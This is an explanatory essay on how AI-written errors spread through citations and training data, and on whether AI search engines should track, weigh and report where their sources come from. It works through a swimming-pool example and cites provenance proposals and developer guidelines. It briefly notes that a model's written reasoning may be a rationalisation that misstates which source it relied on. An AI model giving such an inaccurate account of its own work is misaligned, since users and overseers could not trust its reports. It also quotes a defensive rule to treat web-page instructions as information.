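An AI system's answer can become another system's source. Suppose a model writes a page that gives the wrong year for the opening of a town's swimming pool. A search engine cites the page, a blogger copies the answer, and a second engine finds both pages and reports that two sources agree. The error now looks better supported, even though nobody has found new evidence.

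Starting such a chain can take very little effort. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on websites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week. The researchers had much less success with other topics, perhaps because a false claim about a familiar subject has to compete with existing pages, while an invented term does not.

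AI text also ends up in the models' training data, which companies collect largely from the web. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next version on the first one's output, and so on. Later versions produced increasingly repetitive nonsense, a decline the researchers called model collapse.

Rare information disappears first. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions an unusual side effect of a drug, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 new texts. The chance that none of them mentions the side effect is 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If that happens, a model trained only on those texts can't learn about it, and neither can later models that are each trained only on the previous model's texts.

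The result depends heavily on discarding the human-written data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse. Later in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both replacing the old data each round and adding the new data to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the tenth model's error is ten times the first's. If the data accumulates, the tenth batch is a tenth of the total and adds a hundredth as much error as the first. The tenth model's error is about 1.55 times the first's (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100), and the error stays below 1.65 times the first's however many rounds follow. The group's experiments with small language models showed the same pattern.

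Real training is closer to the second case, because older human writing doesn't vanish when new AI text appears. People also choose and correct some of the AI text they publish, and companies filter what they collect. But keeping the old data doesn't prevent every problem. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed, again in a simplified model, that if a fixed share of the training data is AI-generated, adding more of the same mix eventually stops improving the result.

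Companies can recognise older human writing by its date, but that doesn't help with events since 2022. To find human-written reports of those events, a company has to work out which pages people wrote. If enough AI-written pages repeat a false claim, the claim can enter a model's training data even if the model never collapses.

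## Should AI systems track and report where their sources come from?

When a resident asks an AI search engine whether the council is closing the town's swimming pool, she gets an answer with a few links. The company behind the engine could also record where each page came from, use that record to decide how much to rely on the page, and tell her what it found. A company can do any of these three things without the others, though people who call for provenance in AI answers often treat them as one duty.

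An AI system can record its sources without showing the record to anyone. It can note each page's address, the date it fetched the page, any byline or signature, and any source the page credits. When *Wired* withdrew a made-up story it had published about *Minecraft* weddings, an AI company with such records could have found which of its answers relied on the story. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, because the same records may show what people asked.

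A system can also weigh sources without showing readers how. Ordinary search engines have always ranked some websites above others without explaining each decision to users. Or a system can mark a page as unsigned and then repeat its claims as fact, which tells readers about the source without weighing it.

### What readers can't see in a summary

Someone who opens a web page may notice without trying that it is three years old, that it is selling something, or that the same account posts jokes. An AI summary leaves out most of these clues, which is how a satirical account's boxing result could be presented as fact in Google's AI Overview. The company that produces the summary is in the best position to restore the clues that matter.

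A citation can also make a page look more reliable than it is. Suppose somebody posts the generated accident statement from earlier on an unsigned page, and a search engine links to it with the sentence "A witness saw the van turn without indicating." If a newspaper printed that sentence, readers would assume that a reporter had spoken to the witness, but the search engine has only found text on a page. "An unsigned page describes the van turning without indicating" would be accurate and warn readers that there may have been no witness.

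The best argument for reporting origins is that readers often can't discover them by checking links. If a system fetches 50 pages and cites three, the reader never sees the other 47, one of which may be the original that all three copied. Software can easily compare every page with every other, but that takes 1,225 comparisons, too many for a reader to make. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes a report on market sentiment and picks up a fictional story about a company's coming collapse, after which other systems repeat its report. A reader who opened every link would find real pages that made the claim, but might not discover that they all came from one piece of fiction.

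### Three links about a swimming pool

Suppose the engine answers, "Yes, the pool will close on 31 March because repairs would cost £2 million," and lists three links. One leads to a local newspaper report by a named reporter who covered the council meeting. The report describes the vote but doesn't mention the cost. The other two lead to a town news site and an unsigned page on a website about leisure centres. Both are rewrites of a press release from the company that runs the pool, and the unsigned one is probably AI-written.

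A bare list of links makes this look like one claim with three sources. A fuller record would separate the claims and show what each page contributes.

| | Newspaper report | Town news site | Unsigned page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Local newspaper | A group of volunteers, by its own account | Unknown |
| First-hand information | The vote and the closing date | None found | None found |
| Depends on | The reporter's attendance at the meeting | The company's press release | The same press release |
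| Verified | The council's minutes confirm the vote and the date | The text closely follows the release | The text closely follows the release |
| Only claimed | That the reporter was there | The £2 million cost | The £2 million cost |
| Unknown | Whether cost influenced the vote | Whether anyone checked the cost | Who wrote it, and whether anyone checked the cost |

The closure is well supported, but the cost estimate comes only from the company, which might gain from a high figure if it wants to give up its contract. Few people would read a table like this to learn about a swimming pool, so the resident needs only two sentences: "The council has voted to close the pool on 31 March, according to its minutes and a local newspaper report. The £2 million repair cost comes from the company that runs the pool, and I found no independent estimate."

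These sentences don't mention that one page is probably AI-written, because rewriting a press release adds no evidence about the cost, whether a person or an AI does it. Possible AI authorship would matter more if the unsigned page added something new, such as a lifeguard's account of tiles falling from the ceiling. Even then, the most useful warning for the resident would be that the account appears only on an unsigned page and that the system couldn't trace the lifeguard, which would be accurate even if a person had written the page.

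To produce such a report, the system has to work out that two pages share a source. This is fairly easy if it has found the press release. If it hasn't, a shared mistake can be a useful clue. Suppose the system had put the chance of a common source at 10% before finding that both pages give the same wrong year for the pool's opening. If a page with the same source would repeat the mistake 80% of the time, and an unrelated human writer would make it 1% of the time, the chance of a common source rises to about 90%.

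Shared mistakes are a less reliable sign of copying when language models write the pages, because models often make the same mistakes without copying. If an unrelated model would give the same wrong year 20% of the time, finding that year on both pages raises the chance of a common source to only about 31%. But the system still shouldn't count the pages as independent.

### Proposals for a fuller account

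Marchal and her co-authors, who all work at Google DeepMind or Google Research, make the most complete proposal for such reporting. They want an AI system to supply an audit trail when a user asks for one, like the methods section of a scientific paper. The trail would give the evidence for a conclusion, the tools the system used, how the system vetted its sources, and how it weighed conflicting evidence. It would also state what would change the conclusion. For example, the answer about the pool would no longer hold if the council had reversed its vote since publishing the minutes.

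They compare the weights to Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among the things that contributed to it. The pool example shows why this takes some care. If the system leaves out either the town news site or the unsigned page, the £2 million still appears in its answer, because the other page has the figure too. Testing one page at a time would therefore suggest that neither mattered.

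The Shapley method instead goes through every order in which the pages could be added and, in each, credits the page that first supplies the figure. The two rewrites then get half the credit each, and the newspaper gets none. Three pages have only eight combinations to try, but 20 pages have more than a million, so the system would have to estimate the credit. It would also need to record that both rewrites took the figure from one press release, since an even split could easily look like two sources agreeing.

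A model's explanation of how it weighed its sources is less reliable than such a test. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning models write out may be a rationalisation rather than a faithful record of how they reached an answer. The explanation could name the minutes as the source of an answer that in fact repeated the press release. A log made by the surrounding software can't show how the model used a page either, but it can reliably show which pages the model received.

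The proposal also covers AI systems that get information from each other. When one system queried another, a standard log would record the exact question, its purpose and the first system's credentials. The second system would return a signed reply with a summary of its sources and how it had weighted them. If two systems gave conflicting answers, a third could examine both logs. A system that found a broken chain of signatures would reject the information or warn the user.

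*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that web pages carry a machine-readable statement of how much human supervision they received, on a four-level scale, and a cryptographic record of where their content came from. Search engines could then read this information instead of having to infer it. But publishers would have a reason to claim a higher level than they deserved, and a signature would show who made the statement, not whether an editor had read the page.

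### What AI developers have promised

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. It allows Claude to trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but asks for "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". It also wants Claude to treat instructions on a web page as information, not as commands.

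That guidance covers how Claude should weigh sources, but not what it should tell a user about a website it has good reason to distrust. Elsewhere, Askell and colleagues write that people can depend on AI in a healthy way only if their trust responds to whether the AI deserves it. This supports telling users more, because a reader can't adjust her trust in an answer if she doesn't know what it is based on. The document describes how Askell and colleagues intend Claude to behave, and they warn in the preface that it may not always do so.

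OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its core as a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an October 2025 clarification that models may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. But authority to give instructions is different from credibility. For example, a file in a software project can properly determine which tests a coding assistant runs and still contain a wrong date.

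An August 2026 update to the Spec is more relevant to sourcing. It clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The release notes describe no change since September 2025 that specifically concerns telling users who wrote a cited page, or whether two cited pages have the same origin.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which reproduces the standing instructions for a recent Claude model in the company's chat apps, gives more specific guidance. Claude should say when it can't verify a name, figure or web address it gives, and admit that it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one. The prompt also tells Claude not to call a user by a name inferred from an email address or username, because that would be an unverified claim about who the user is. The same reasoning applies to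 naming the author of an unsigned web page.

Outsiders could test how well models report their sources. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that OpenAI has released the prompts it used to evaluate its models against an earlier version of its Model Spec. In a similar test, outsiders could give a model two rewrites of one press release and check whether it presents them as independent confirmation.

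### What readers do with citations

Reporting the origin of sources helps only if readers notice the information and use it well. Most seem to ignore links, and people may click on them even less often than they say. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Bandara and colleagues cite figures from the marketing company Semrush showing that 93% of searches in AI search modes end without a click, compared with about 60% of Google searches generally. Many of those people may have got what they needed, but they didn't check where it came from.

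Links can influence people who never open them. In a 2025 experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Yifan Ding and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more with citations, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but some of them may have been suspicious to begin with, so this doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust. The result for random citations suggests that many readers take the mere presence of a link as a sign of quality.

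Longer explanations may have the same effect. Marchal and colleagues cite 2021 research by Gagan Bansal and others as evidence that people given a complex explanation may ignore it or become too confident simply because they received one. A detailed provenance report could therefore make a badly sourced answer look well researched.

This is a good reason to put the most important information about a source in the answer itself and leave the rest for readers who ask. "The £2 million repair cost comes from the company that runs the pool" is hardly longer than the bare claim, and readers can see where the figure came from without opening anything. Marchal and colleagues similarly suggest interfaces that let users open the evidence behind a claim. They also propose different visual markers for a scientific consensus and for a summary of blog posts, although readers could come to trust a marker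 as uncritically as they trust a link.

The earlier experiments on news headlines give some reason to expect short source notes to work, because naming a distrusted publisher made people doubt plausible headlines. AI answers usually sound plausible, so source information might matter more for them, but this needs direct testing. Researchers could give people the same answers, including some false claims, with either bare links or short notes about origin, and see whether the notes help people reject the false claims without also rejecting the true ones.

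### When reporting origins does harm

One objection to reporting origins is that a text's origin doesn't determine its quality. A council clerk can use a model to word accurate minutes, and a careless reporter can get a vote wrong without using one. Marchal and colleagues agree that AI generation doesn't make content untrustworthy. This is a strong argument against marking pages simply as "human" or "AI", but not against reporting that a figure comes from an interested company or that nobody has taken responsibility for a page. Those facts bear on whether to believe a claim even if a person wrote every word.

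Labels based on a page's style would also harm honest writers. Even a very accurate detector would mislabel some human-written pages, and the label could reappear each time a search company's answer cited one of them. A blogger might never find out about the label, unlike a student accused by her teacher, who can show her drafts.

The company could keep these guesses private and use them only to weigh sources, but that wouldn't remove the harm. The blogger would lose readers without knowing why, and writers whose style resembles a model's would lose the most. It would be fairer to treat a suspicious style as a reason to look for a second source. If the system found one, the blogger's page would keep its full weight. If it didn't, the company could truthfully tell readers that the claim appears on only one page.

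People are less willing to believe true headlines that carry an AI label, so even a correct label can mislead. Repeating publishers' own disclosures could put honest publishers at a disadvantage, though it seems safer. Few publishers disclose their use of AI, so a system that relied on disclosures would warn readers about those few and not about the others that use it. A system that repeats a disclosure should include how the publisher checked the text, because "Translated with AI and checked by an editor" is much more informative than "AI-generated".

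The danger is greater for people who write anonymously for their own safety. Desai and colleagues found that some models can name the writer of an unsigned text. A search engine built on such a model might be able to name a whistleblower, and would be more likely to do so if instructed to report as much as possible about each source. The search engine should therefore give only names that the author or publisher has attached to the text. The company running it shouldn't store its guesses about authorship either, because an employer or government could obtain them. Marchal and colleagues raise the similar concern that governments or companies could use provenance records in general for surveillance.

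Some publishers will try to exploit the systems' rules. If systems rank named authors higher, content farms can invent names, as the *Argonaut* did with its reporters. If they rank first-hand accounts higher, a model can easily add "I was at the meeting". Companies can make this harder by rewarding things that are difficult to fake, such as a long record of accurate reporting or agreement with official minutes. They should also separate a page's claims about itself from what the system has confirmed. Such rules would disadvantage a new local website with no record, unless the system also gave the site credit for individual claims that could be checked.

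Letting a few AI companies decide which publishers deserve belief is also risky. If an AI system tells readers that a page repeats a press release, anyone can check that claim, and readers still largely decide for themselves whether to trust the publisher. An overall trust score is much harder to dispute because readers can't see how the company arrived at it.

### What is feasible now

AI companies could begin by keeping a record of sources, since their software already handles the necessary information. The software can save the address, date, byline and credited source of each page it uses, and delete the user's question sooner than the rest of the record. It can also group pages that share long passages or link to the same original. This grouping will miss some thorough rewrites, so an answer should read "I found one source for this figure" rather than "there is only one source".

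An AI system can partly weigh its sources. It can prefer a council's minutes to a rewritten press release, and search again when an important claim appears on only one unsigned page. It can't yet reliably give each source an exact weight. Percentages in an answer would look more precise than they were, so it would be better to state plainly which source supports which claim.

Reporting where sources come from requires more selection than tracking it. A search engine can already name a page's publisher, attribute a claim to the company that made it, and report that it couldn't identify an author. These details are most useful when they would change what a reader does. Someone checking a library's opening hours needs only a link to its website, but someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine should know that a report of side effects comes from an unsigned page.

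Other facts need signed records. A web address shows where the software found a press release, but if the release has moved through several websites, only a signature can show that the wording still matches what the company issued. The same is true of text that passes through a chain of AI systems. The benefits depend on how many companies take part, and Marchal and colleagues warn that the arrangement will have gaps if major developers stay out. Somebody could also point to a missing signature to cast doubt on genuine content, so for now an AI system should mention one only when the supposed publisher normally signs its work. A valid signature is worth reporting, as long as the system doesn't present it as proof that the statement is true.

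When an AI system can only guess who wrote something, it should usually report that it doesn't know and leave out the guess. Suppose a post under a pseudonym describes dangerously low staffing on a hospital ward, and the writer claims to be a nurse there. The system can report that the account is anonymous, that it couldn't confirm the writer's job, and whether the hospital's published staffing figures fit the story. It shouldn't add that the prose resembles an AI model's or a particular nurse's.
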